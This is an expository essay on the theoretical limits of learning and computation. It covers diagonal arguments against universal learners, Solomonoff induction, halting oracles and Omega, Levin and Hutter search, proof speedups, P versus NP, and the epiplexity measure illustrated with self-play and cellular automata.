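The no-free-lunch theorem about averages depends on treating all problems as equally likely. Belot calls his results "absolute" because he counts sequences instead of assigning probabilities to problems. If a learner is right about every bit from some point on, the rest of the sequence is the learner's guess about how the beginning continues. So each finite beginning leads to only one sequence that the learner can learn this way. One can number all the finite beginnings, but Cantor proved that one can't number all the infinite sequences, so the learner fails on almost all of them.

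Most of those failures are on sequences that no computer could produce. If only computable sequences count, the successes and the failures are both countably infinite, so neither set is larger. Belot then considers a game in which a friend and an enemy of the learner take turns adding blocks of bits to a growing sequence. The friend wants the learner to succeed, which now requires only that the fraction of its predictions that are wrong approaches zero. The enemy can still win with a mechanical strategy. On each turn, she adds at least as many bits as the sequence already has, each the opposite of what the learner predicts, so that at least half of its predictions so far are wrong. Mathematicians treat a set of sequences as very small if an enemy can always keep the resulting sequence out of it.

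Although this result is strong for the space of sequences, it implies little about the world, because few natural processes behave like an adversary who knows the learner's program and can add as many bits as she likes.

### How complex a powerful learner must be

If no learner can handle every computable sequence, perhaps a short, elegant program could at least handle all the fairly simple ones. Legg proved that this is impossible too. Suppose a learner can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. The sequence constructed against it must lie outside that range, so its complexity is more than n. But a program can produce that sequence by running the learner and reversing its guesses, which takes only a fixed number c of bits beyond the learner's own code. So

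n < K(sequence) ≤ K(learner) + c.

The learner's complexity is therefore more than n − c, so a simple learner can't learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. It can still learn some very complex ones. For example, "always predict 0" eventually succeeds on a million random digits followed by endless zeros.

Legg also showed that slightly more than n bits are enough. Some programs of up to n bits print for ever, while the rest stop or get stuck, and no general method can tell which are which. But a learner can store h, the number of these programs that print for ever. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs until h of them have printed far enough to include that bit, then follows one that fits the data. Eventually, only programs that print for ever get that far. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,020 bits.

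The theorem limits what a program can gain by rewriting itself without new data. If a short program writes a learner, then "run this program and take its output" is a short description of that learner, so the range of sequences it is guaranteed to learn is also small. Even a long series of upgrades hardly helps. If a fixed rule makes each version from the one before, it would take about 10³⁰⁰ upgrades, a number roughly a thousand binary digits long, to reach a version that learns every sequence up to 1,000 bits more complex than the original learner.

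Legg shows that no consistent formal system can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to complexity n once n passes some limit, even though such programs exist. He puts this limit on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices. If the system could prove this, a short program could search through the proofs until it found such a proof and then print the learner. The learner would then have a short description, which contradicts the fact that it must be complex.

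### Does the world contain such sequences?

Simple learners miss common patterns. Laplace's rule, for example, would never detect that day and night alternate. The sequences that defeat more capable learners are less familiar, because producing them requires running the learner at every step. An opponent with a copy of the learner can do that, so the danger is real in games and in contests between programs. The weather can't produce such sequences this way, because it contains no copy of the forecaster's software.

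Legg gives a more general reason to think that the worst sequences don't matter in practice. He describes a short predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It finds the first program, in alphabetical order, that has printed the data seen so far and at least one more bit, and predicts that next bit. The predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program can produce the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, apart from a limited number of slower bits at the start. By the 300th bit, this limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Any program that computes a sequence outside the predictor's range would have to exceed the limit again and again.

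The reach claim is nearly true, at least for prediction. Given unlimited time and data, one short program can learn any pattern that a feasible computation could keep producing, and a person could carry out the program's instructions by hand. The complexity in Legg's theorem is needed only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

None of this helps with the time claim. Legg's short program takes about 10⁶⁰ steps to make one prediction after 100 bits. A learner fast enough to be useful fails to predict some sequences that are also fast to compute, so the world may well contain some of them.

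The argument also assumes that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg, who quotes him, thinks this is hard to judge. If some natural sequence is incomputable, no computable learner can predict every bit correctly from some point on, because otherwise a program could print the sequence. People would fail on such a sequence, and so would every machine they could build.

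### Does Solomonoff induction escape?

Since Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, Putnam's argument shows that it can't be computable. Levin's version includes programs that may stop printing. A computer can list all of these, though it can't list exactly those that print for ever. It can also estimate the probability that the mixture gives to any string, and the estimate can only rise towards the true value as the computer runs more programs for longer. The mixture itself belongs to the class it mixes, which seems to rule out a diagonal argument.

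Sterkenburg argues that relaxing the requirement does not avoid the problem. Predicting the next bit means dividing the probability of the longer string by the probability of the shorter one. Both estimates rise as the computation continues, so their ratio can go up or down, and nobody can tell how far it still is from the right answer. The predictions therefore don't meet even the relaxed requirement. Relaxing it again, to accept every predictor whose forecasts a computer can approximate in this looser way, doesn't help, because someone with a halting oracle could repeat Putnam's construction against any member of this larger class. The same problem recurs with each further relaxation, so none of these classes contains a predictor that is universal for that class.

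A forecaster also has to stop calculating at some point and give a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and has a blind spot like any other. Sterkenburg argues that if a method must be both universal and computable, we should conclude that no universal method exists, rather than call Solomonoff induction the best available compromise.

He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence because it gives some weight to every program, not because it gives more to short ones. A mixture that gave more weight to some 500-bit program than to a 50-bit one would have the same long-run guarantee. A slight preference for simplicity remains, because infinitely many weights can add up to one only if nearly all long programs get tiny weights. But that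 preference is too weak to decide between two theories that a scientist would actually compare.

Some researchers call Solomonoff induction a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg finds this advice almost empty. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on running time, and every approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. He says the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather researchers study the biases their methods actually have.

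Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction as a description of the best possible learning with unlimited computing time. Their regret bound supports this, and they use an extra tape to answer the objection about universal machines. They also think an AI system with far more computing power than its rivals could aim for a similar bound. A system with less computing power can't start with a complete set of hypotheses, so it will keep finding new candidate programs and has to build up its bias as it goes.

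The two sides are mostly answering different questions. An unachievable ideal can still set a limit on what anyone could achieve. Shannon's infinitely fast codebreaker can't exist, but since even she would need about 27 letters, 15 won't be enough for any real codebreaker. Ebtekar and colleagues' argument is sound as long as they use Solomonoff induction in this way. But for every computable learner, there is some sequence on which it falls behind the ideal without limit, so the ideal's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to any learner that somebody could build.

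### Halting oracles and Omega

No computable learner that always answers can learn every sequence in a family that Belot discusses. Each sequence begins with a row of ones and then a zero, and the number of ones identifies a program that prints the whole sequence. A learner could count the ones, find that program on a standard list, and run it. But other sequences begin the same way even though the program identified by their ones never prints another bit. A learner that must always answer can't wait forever for such a program, and if it sets a time limit, it may keep making mistakes on a program that is merely slow.

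A halting oracle would remove the difficulty by showing in advance whether the wait will end. Another diagonal argument shows that no computer can do this in general. Suppose a program H could determine whether any program halts. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, loops forever if H returns "halts", and stops if H returns "never halts". Whichever result H returned for P would be wrong.

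With a halting oracle, a mind could learn every computable sequence. It would go through the list of all programs, use the oracle to skip those that will never print the next bit, and follow the first one that fits the data. Wrong programs earlier in the list would eventually fail, so the mind would make only a finite number of mistakes. It could also settle famous mathematical problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true exactly when a program that searches for a counterexample never halts. A halting oracle is the one clear case of a transcendent capacity, because no amount of time or memory would give a computable learner the same ability.

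Data are a subtler matter, because of a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin called Omega. It is the probability that a universal machine will halt if coin tosses supply its program. Each program of length |p| comes up with probability 2^−|p|, so

Ω = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that halt.

The first n binary digits of Omega determine whether any program of up to n bits halts. Suppose the first three digits are 101, so that Omega lies between 5/8 and 6/8. A computer runs all programs in parallel and adds up the probabilities of those that have halted. If the programs 0 and 110 have halted, the total is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. If the program 10 also halted, it would add 1/4 and bring the total to 7/8, which is more than Omega, so it never halts. The same reasoning works for any n. Once the total reaches the number given by the first n digits, any other program of up to n bits that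 halted would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total past Omega.

So for programs up to any fixed length, a finite piece of data and a great deal of time can replace a halting oracle. For programs of up to n bits, the time needed is at least as long as the longest run of any that halts, and it grows faster with n than any computable function. No finite amount of data can replace an oracle that answers for programs of every length.

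Getting the data is the other obstacle. A computer that had the first n digits could find everything that programs of up to n bits print before they halt, and then print something else. So no program much shorter than n bits can produce those digits. Guessing them by coin toss succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a correct guess can't be confirmed. If the guess is too low, the total eventually exceeds it by too much, but if it is too high, the computer keeps waiting forever.

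No known physical process supplies them either. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (1994) observes that algorithms can express all known physical laws. Quantum measurements may produce bits that no program could predict, but nothing in the theory ties those bits to Omega, so they are no more useful here than coin tosses. Even if some crystal did flash the digits of Omega, we would find it hard to recognise them. If the digits implied that a program halts, we could confirm this by running the program until it did. If they implied that it never halts, running it could refute this but never confirm it, so we would have to rely on the crystal's past accuracy.

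A learner with an oracle that determines whether any ordinary program halts would still not be the best possible learner. Putnam's construction also works against it, producing a sequence that it fails to learn but that a program with access to the same oracle could compute. To learn every sequence computable with that oracle, the learner would need a stronger one that determines whether programs with access to the first oracle halt. The same construction would then apply to the learner with the stronger oracle, which would need a still stronger one, and so on.

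## What faster search and stronger proof systems add

Even without a halting oracle, a higher mind could find in an hour what people would need billions of years to find. A defender of the strong claim can reply that this gap is only a constant factor, a multiple that stays the same however large the problem is, and that faster machines can make up for it.

The theory of universal machines seems to support this reply. *Fundamentals of Computing* (Levin, 2020) describes a machine that imitates any other by looking up each step in the other machine's program. If the program is c symbols long and runs for T steps, the imitation takes about c²T steps. A program of 1,000 symbols therefore runs about a million times slower, whatever its input. So a learner that has a better mind's program can match that mind with a fixed slowdown, but a learner without the program must search for it, which can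 take far longer than imitation.

### Costs that hardware can't cover

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n² steps, while trying every string of n bits takes about 2ⁿ. Computer scientists call the number of steps *polynomial* if it stays below some fixed power of n, and *exponential* if it grows like 2ⁿ. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the gap between the two is usually so vast that we should treat it as qualitative. He compares it to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The distinction is only a rule of thumb, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless, though he notes that such methods rarely arise.

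Faster hardware helps very differently in the two cases. With an n² method, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large. With a 2ⁿ method, it can handle problems that are ten bits longer. Levin gives rough physical limits on computing power, which show how little exhaustive search could ever gain from better machines:

| Computer | Steps, at most | Longest answer it could find by trying every string | Largest n it could handle with an n² method |
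|---|---|---|---|
| A personal computer, over a short time | 10²³ | 76 bits | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| A shell of machines using all the Sun's light | 10⁴⁶ | 152 bits | 10²³ |
| Much of the known universe | 10⁹² | 305 bits | 10⁴⁶ |

Turning the universe into a computer would add 229 bits to the answers that exhaustive search can find, or about 29 characters of text.

The reach claim is easy to satisfy because it ignores these resource requirements. Aaronson imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10²⁰ bits, more than any two people will ever exchange. A computer with this table could pass any conversational test of intelligence. The table is finite, so computability theory can't rule it out, but it would never fit inside the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks computers can't pass such a test has to base the argument on the resources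 required. The same applies to anyone who thinks a higher mind could pass some finite test that people never could.

### Levin's universal search

Levin published a much better general search method in 1973. It works on problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, such as finding the factors of a number. Like the approximation of universal induction, the method runs every program in parallel and gives each program of L bits a share 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time, but it also checks whatever each one prints. According to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, if some program of L bits finds an answer, then

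total time ≤ 2ᴸ × (that program's running time + the time to check its answer).

For L = 100, which is about 12 characters of text, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the program takes one second to run on its own, Levin search may need 4 × 10²² years, around three trillion times the age of the universe.

Still, Levin search is much faster than trying every answer. Suppose the answer is a million bits long and a 100-bit program can calculate it. Trying every answer could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but Levin search's slowdown relative to the program depends on the length of the program, not the length of the answer, and it stays the same as the problems get larger. If there is an undiscovered 100-bit program that factors numbers faster than any method we have, Levin search is at most about 10³⁰ times slower than that program on numbers of any size. Anyone who can write down Levin search therefore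 has a factoring method within a constant factor of the best possible one. The defender is right in this sense, but no one can supply hardware 10³⁰ times faster to make up for the slowdown.

Hutter discusses an even cruder search that numbers all the programs and gives the first one every second step, the second one every second step of those left over, and so on, so the programs run in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. A more careful version of Levin search is one of the programs on the list, so the crude search is at most a constant factor slower than it. By the same reasoning, if a physicist's brain is a computer, the crude search solves any problem with checkable answers at most a constant factor more slowly than she does. Hutter warns that the mathematical notation for ignoring constant factors can be "severely misleading", because it makes no distinction between a factor of 10⁴² and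 a factor of 1.

Better concepts reduce the factor without changing what the search can find. Suppose a learner gives short names to operations it often needs, and this shortens the 100-bit program to 60 bits. The factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰, so the search is about a trillion times faster. Programs that don't use the new names become slightly longer, which makes them slower to find. Some problems that the learner could previously solve only in principle become solvable in practice.

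### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter found a way to avoid the large multiplying factor. His algorithm starts from a precise specification of a problem, which may be a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes at once:

- The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in some formal system. It looks for proofs that a program always gives the specified answer and never takes longer than a stated time bound.
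- The second gets another 10% and calculates these time bounds for the input at hand.
- The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs whichever program currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then from the beginning for two, then four, then eight, and stops when a program finishes.

Let t(x) be the proven time bound of any such program on the input x. Hutter proves that his algorithm takes at most

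5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on the program but not on x. The 5 comes from the third process. Because of the restarts and the doubling, it may take up to four times as many steps as the bound, and it gets only four fifths of the time. Calculating the bound is usually quick, so for large enough inputs the algorithm is only about five times slower than the best program with the required proofs, even if nobody has discovered that program.

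One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes a multiple of n²·⁸¹. Nobody knew whether a method taking a multiple of n² log n existed. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of about five of it on sufficiently large tables.

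But the cost of discovering the method hasn't gone away. It is now in c, which Hutter estimates as

c = 40 × 2^(ℓ+1) × (a multiple of ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps if we take the unspecified multiple as 1. Most useful formal proofs are far longer. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", but he also notes that the algorithm can remember its progress through the proofs, so it has to pay c only once for each specification. Human discoveries work in a similar way. Strassen had to find his method only once, and anyone who read his paper could use it without repeating the work.

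The algorithm also needs a formal specification, and Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, which include most searches for a scientific explanation.

Another limit, which Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter, is that the formal system the algorithm searches can't prove that the algorithm itself is correct. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So a reasoner that accepted only programs it could prove correct in that system would have to reject Hutter's algorithm.

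### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some solvable problems have no fastest program, even ignoring constant factors. Levin states the theorem for a particular yes-or-no problem. For any program that solves it in t(x) steps, another solves it in about log t(x) steps. Where the first program takes 10³⁰⁰ steps, the second takes about 1,000 and a third about 10, up to constant factors. For any computable speedup chosen in advance, there is a similar problem that allows a greater one.

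The speed-up applies only to large enough inputs, and the size required may grow with each faster program. On any single input, the speed-up is limited because no program can be faster than one that stores the answer and prints it.

Blum's theorem disproves the general claim that one solver can be faster than another only by a constant factor. The slowest program in the series already solves the problem, so the faster ones solve nothing new in principle, though each is faster than the last by a factor that grows without limit. A self-improving system could keep making such upgrades forever, but Hutter notes that the faster programs get longer and that no computer can generate the sequence. His own algorithm doesn't contradict Blum's theorem because it ignores any program without a proof of correctness and of a time bound that is quick to calculate. On Blum's problem, the programs that are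 much faster than Hutter's algorithm must lack at least one of these proofs. A reasoner with stronger axioms might prove some of these programs correct and use them.

Blum designed his problem to have this property, so it doesn't show how often such problems come up in practice. Many problems have the opposite property. Levin describes Michael Rabin's 1959 theorem that for every time limit that is itself quick enough to calculate, there is a problem that some program can solve within a constant factor of that limit and no program can solve much faster. Chess, Go and checkers also have a minimum solving time when players use boards of any size. Any program that can work out who will win from every position must take exponential time on some of them. If a higher mind is a computer, these minimums apply to it too, and on a problem of Rabin's kind it can beat an optimal program only by a constant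 factor.

### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

Proofs are a more familiar example of better concepts. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Given enough time, a computer could find every theorem in a system by listing all the proofs. But even when two systems prove the same theorems, a theorem may have a short proof in one and an impossibly long proof in the other.

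Kurt Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. It concerns a series of systems starting with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The next system also deals with sets of numbers, the one after that with sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that each system can shorten some proofs from the previous one by more than any computable amount, as Buss (2021) explains in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. He measured length by the number of steps. Gödel never published a proof, but other logicians later proved the claim for the number of symbols, and Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

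The effect comes from sentences about their own proofs, such as "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could show this by checking the proof. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof, but any proof it gives must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent can instead use the short argument from consistency given above.

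Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved a more general theorem in 1971, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a version that a computer has checked. Start with a system that contains enough arithmetic, and add as a new axiom any sentence A that the system can't prove. For every computable function f, some theorem S of the old system satisfies

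size of smallest old proof of S > f(size of smallest new proof of S).

The reason is that no computer can decide in general what follows from such axioms. For any sentence B, the new system has a short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom. If some computable f limited how much longer the old proofs could be, a computer could check every proof in the old system up to that length to find out whether the old axioms prove "A or B". The old axioms prove "A or B" exactly when they prove B with "not A" added. So the computer could decide what follows from the old axioms and "not A", which is impossible.

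In this theorem, the stronger system also proves A, which the weaker one can't. If two systems prove the same theorems, the speed-up has a computable bound. To compute it for proofs of up to n symbols, one can list all such proofs in one system, search for a proof of each conclusion in the other, and take the length of the longest proof found.

The computable amount can still be enormous. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) shows this for two systems that deal only with the addition of whole numbers. Both prove every true sentence about this addition and no false ones. One has a separate axiom for each prime number p, which states that every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p. The other instead has the principle of induction, which states that if something holds for 0, and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x,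 then it holds for every number.

Every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2ⁿ). Pakhomov and Daoud express this statement in a formula whose length grows only polynomially with n. Induction gives a short proof, because a single argument covers every divisor. A proof in the system without induction needs an axiom for a prime close to 2^(2ⁿ), and that axiom alone is more than 2^(2ⁿ − 1) symbols long. For n = 10, the proof has more than 10³⁰⁷ symbols.

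Induction is a clear case of a better idea that doesn't extend reach. A reasoner with only the axioms about primes could in principle prove everything that a reasoner with induction can, but no possible hardware would let it write out this proof. It could still adopt induction, so the advantage isn't a transcendent capacity. The time claim fails here unless "equipment" includes ideas like induction.

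New vocabulary doesn't always shorten proofs much. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes work by Caldon and Ignjatovič on PRA, a basic system of arithmetic. Adding one stronger form of induction shortens some proofs super-exponentially, but the paper reports that certain richer systems, whose language also covers sets of numbers, hardly shorten proofs any further.

Adopting an axiom that proves new theorems is riskier than adopting a new method of search. The old system can't prove the new axiom, so the reasoner must accept it for some other reason, such as its plausibility or past success. If the axiom is false, a short proof that uses it may be worthless. A system could try many candidate axioms, but it would have no general test for which ones were true.

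### Hard problems and typical problems

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Trying every string takes exponential time, but Gödel thought a machine might do it in a number of steps proportional to n or n². If so, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

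His question became the *P versus NP* problem. P is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. If the two were equal, finding a solution would never be much harder than checking one. Gödel's suggestion would then be close to correct, and anyone who could follow short proofs could in principle build a machine to find them. Nearly all complexity theorists believe P and NP are different, but nobody had proved it when Aaronson wrote.

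If P and NP are different, some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved by any efficient method. That limit would apply even to a more intelligent mind, as long as that mind is a computer. Aaronson points out that the problems complexity theorists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers. So complexity theory gives no reason to expect a mind that finds all such problems easy.

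Critics object that this concerns only the worst cases. A problem counts as hard if even a few strange inputs take exponential time, and the inputs people care about may be much easier. An approximate answer is also often good enough. A delivery company can save fuel with a route slightly longer than the shortest one.

Aaronson answers the objection that only unusual inputs are hard by pointing out that complexity theorists also study average cases. Cryptography relies on problems that are hard for randomly chosen inputs, and for a few problems, such as calculating discrete logarithms, random inputs are known to be as hard as the worst ones. But people seldom need to solve randomly chosen problems, and Aaronson admits that the structured problems they usually face are difficult to define.

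His best example of such structure is the *pigeonhole principle*: 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. A person sees this at once by comparing the two numbers. When Aaronson wrote, standard programs for solving logical puzzles, given the same problem as a long logical formula, would try one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of such methods need exponential time to solve it. The program can still reach the answer in principle, but it lacks the person's concept of counting.

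The objection about typical cases therefore doesn't support the view that better minds need only better hardware. If typical problems are easy with the right concept, a mind that has the concept can be exponentially faster than one that doesn't. Hardware would be the main difference between minds only if existing learners already had nearly the best methods for the problems they face.

Aaronson asks how mathematicians have made so much progress if finding proofs is intractable in general. He suggests that they may favour problems whose special structure makes them easier. If they do, we can infer little from their success about how many other problems would be easy for a mind with different concepts.

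## Information that computation can add for a bounded learner

Better concepts can save a mind a vast amount of work, but a basic theorem of information theory seems to rule out getting them by thinking alone.

### The data processing inequality

The *mutual information* between two things, written I(A; B), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a fair coin has landed under a cup. A witness names the right side 90% of the time, so her report gives 0.53 of the possible one bit of information about the coin. She tells a friend, who repeats her report correctly 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it. His version is right 82% of the time and gives 0.32 bits. If he always repeated her report exactly, his version would give 0.53 bits, and nothing he could do with her report alone would give more.

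The *data processing inequality* is the general rule. If W is the thing of interest, X is data about it, and someone computes Y from X with no other access to W, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can add up what X and Y together reveal about W in either order, so

I(W; X) + I(W; Y | X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y).

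Here I(W; Y | X) is the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X. It is zero because Y came from X alone. The last term can't be negative, so I(W; Y) can't exceed I(W; X). This holds however clever the computation is, and whether or not it uses random numbers. The theorem that short programs create no information, from the discussion of universal induction, sets a similar limit for individual strings.

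### A champion that knew only the rules

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion program for the board game Go, began by studying many games between people. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. Yudkowsky pointed out in his MIRI reply to Chollet that after three days it played far better than any person, with a much simpler design than AlphaGo's and no precomputed features. He wouldn't expect even the most talented person to beat a professional of the lowest rank if they had to work out the whole strategy of Go alone.

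AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest moves in a given position and estimate who would win. During each game, it used the network to search ahead, and the search usually found better moves than the network had first suggested. It then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner. The program received no outside information about Go after training began, yet it ended up playing far better than the people who built it.

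This doesn't violate the inequality, because the rules already determine which moves are best. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last one wins. Anyone who knows these rules can work out that the first player should take one counter and then always leave a multiple of four. The same kind of reasoning would solve Go in principle. But each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, far more than the 10⁹² steps that Levin gave as a rough limit for a computer made from much of the known universe.

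A reasoner with unlimited time is never uncertain about the best move in a given position, so both sides of the inequality are zero. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the general point that the inequality concerns random variables and does not help in choosing a method. Two learners can obey the same limit and still differ greatly in how much of the fixed information they can use with finite resources.

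Li and colleagues instead attribute such successes to an external signal, such as a proof checker or a fixed judge. They argue that a model trained only on its own output can't gain information about its task. If D is the data the learner already has and S is the signal, the signal can add at most I(W; S | D). This may well explain why some language models get worse when they learn from their own text, but it doesn't explain Go well. In Go, the signal is who won, which anyone with the rules can compute from the moves. If the rules are part of D, the signal adds zero bits, yet the program improves. If the rules are outside the model, the signal can't add more information than the rules contain.

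Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, and its trained network contains tens of millions of numbers. The result of a game is valuable to a learner that hasn't had time to work it out, but mutual information doesn't measure that value.

### Structure and randomness on a limited budget

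Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing time into account. They start from three statements that have mathematical support if learners have unlimited time, but that seem false in practice:

- No deterministic process can increase information. Yet programs learn from self-play, and mathematicians derive new results from old axioms.
- The order of the data makes no difference to how much information they contain. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left.
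- A model can at best match the process that produced its data, so it can't learn more than that process contains. Yet people who study simple simulated worlds discover moving objects in them that appear nowhere in the rules.

Their measure applies to a source of data, X, and a time limit, T. Like Goldblum and colleagues' code for labels, it counts the length |P| of a program P that predicts the data, plus the program's expected log loss. Let P* be the program that makes the total

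|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

as small as possible, among all programs that run within the time limit. (E stands for the expected value.) The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of this program, and their *time-bounded entropy* is its expected loss:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with this budget can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it. Suppose a simple simulation starts from 1,000 random bits and produces a million bits of data, and only three programs are worth considering:

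| Program | Length in bits | Expected loss in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 50% every time (fast) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Recognise common patterns (slower) | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| Find the starting bits and rerun the simulation (extremely slow) | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

A learner with a tiny budget can run only the first program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits and almost everything looks random. With a moderate budget, the second program is best and the epiplexity of the same data is 20,000 bits. With an enormous budget, it falls to 500 bits.

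### A generator of apparent randomness

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. One generator in common use takes a secret key as its seed and encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finzi and colleagues prove that for learners limited to polynomial time, a generator that turns k bits into n bits satisfies

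H(output) − H(seed) > n − k − nε − c,

where ε is the tiny advantage that an efficient test might still have and c is a constant. If a secure generator turns 256 bits into a million, the increase is nearly a million bits. With unlimited time there is no increase, because a reasoner can try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and find one that fits.

The proof relies on the earlier point that few strings can be compressed by much. Compared with always predicting 50%, a predictor can save ten bits or more on at most one string in 1,024. If it saved ten bits or more on a larger share of the generator's outputs, checking for such savings would be an efficient way to tell those outputs from coin tosses, which a secure generator rules out. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist. Cryptographers generally believe this, but nobody has proved it, and it would be false if P equalled NP.

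A deterministic process can therefore increase information for a bounded learner, but in this case the learner can't use it. The epiplexity of the output stays close to a constant because the best program available to the learner is a short one that predicts 50% every time. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) observes that a completely random signal contains the most information but is among the least valuable to learn from.

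Finzi and colleagues have no equally strong theorem for structure. They prove that for some sources, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the data. This lower bound grows very slowly, and the proof doesn't identify any such source. The case that computation can create a lot of learnable structure rests on their experiments.

### Three rules and what networks learn from them

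Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. They add up a network's loss on each batch of data just before it learns from that batch, then subtract the trained network's loss on the same batches. The difference is roughly the number of bits of structure the network learned.

A stricter method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes this method in full and puts its computation at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training, though Finzi and colleagues report that it is typically two to ten times slower than the rough method. The rough estimates are usually several times higher than the strict ones, but both tend to rank datasets similarly.

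Their first experiment used *cellular automata*, here rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, trained networks to predict the last row from the first, and estimated both measures for 100 million tokens, the units that a language model reads. They compared three rules:

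| Rule | New value of each cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | The networks soon predicted perfectly, so there was little randomness and little structure |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | The networks made no progress, so there was maximum randomness and no structure |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if at least one neighbour is 1 | The networks kept improving slowly, so there was some randomness and a lot of structure |

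Rule 15 is easy because the 48 reversals cancel out, so the last row is the first one shifted 48 places. Rules 30 and 54 are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run. But rule 30's output is effectively noise for the networks, while rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide.

### Learning more than the source contains

A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to reason back from the clues. Finzi and colleagues took this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and tested the idea with rule 30. They ran the rule for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The program that produced the data only had to run the rule and delete those cells, but the network had to infer what was missing.

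With h cells hidden, the networks reached the lowest possible loss, h bits, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This growth would be expected if they tested all 2ʰ ways of filling the hidden cells and eliminated those that conflicted with the output so far. Epiplexity also rose with h.

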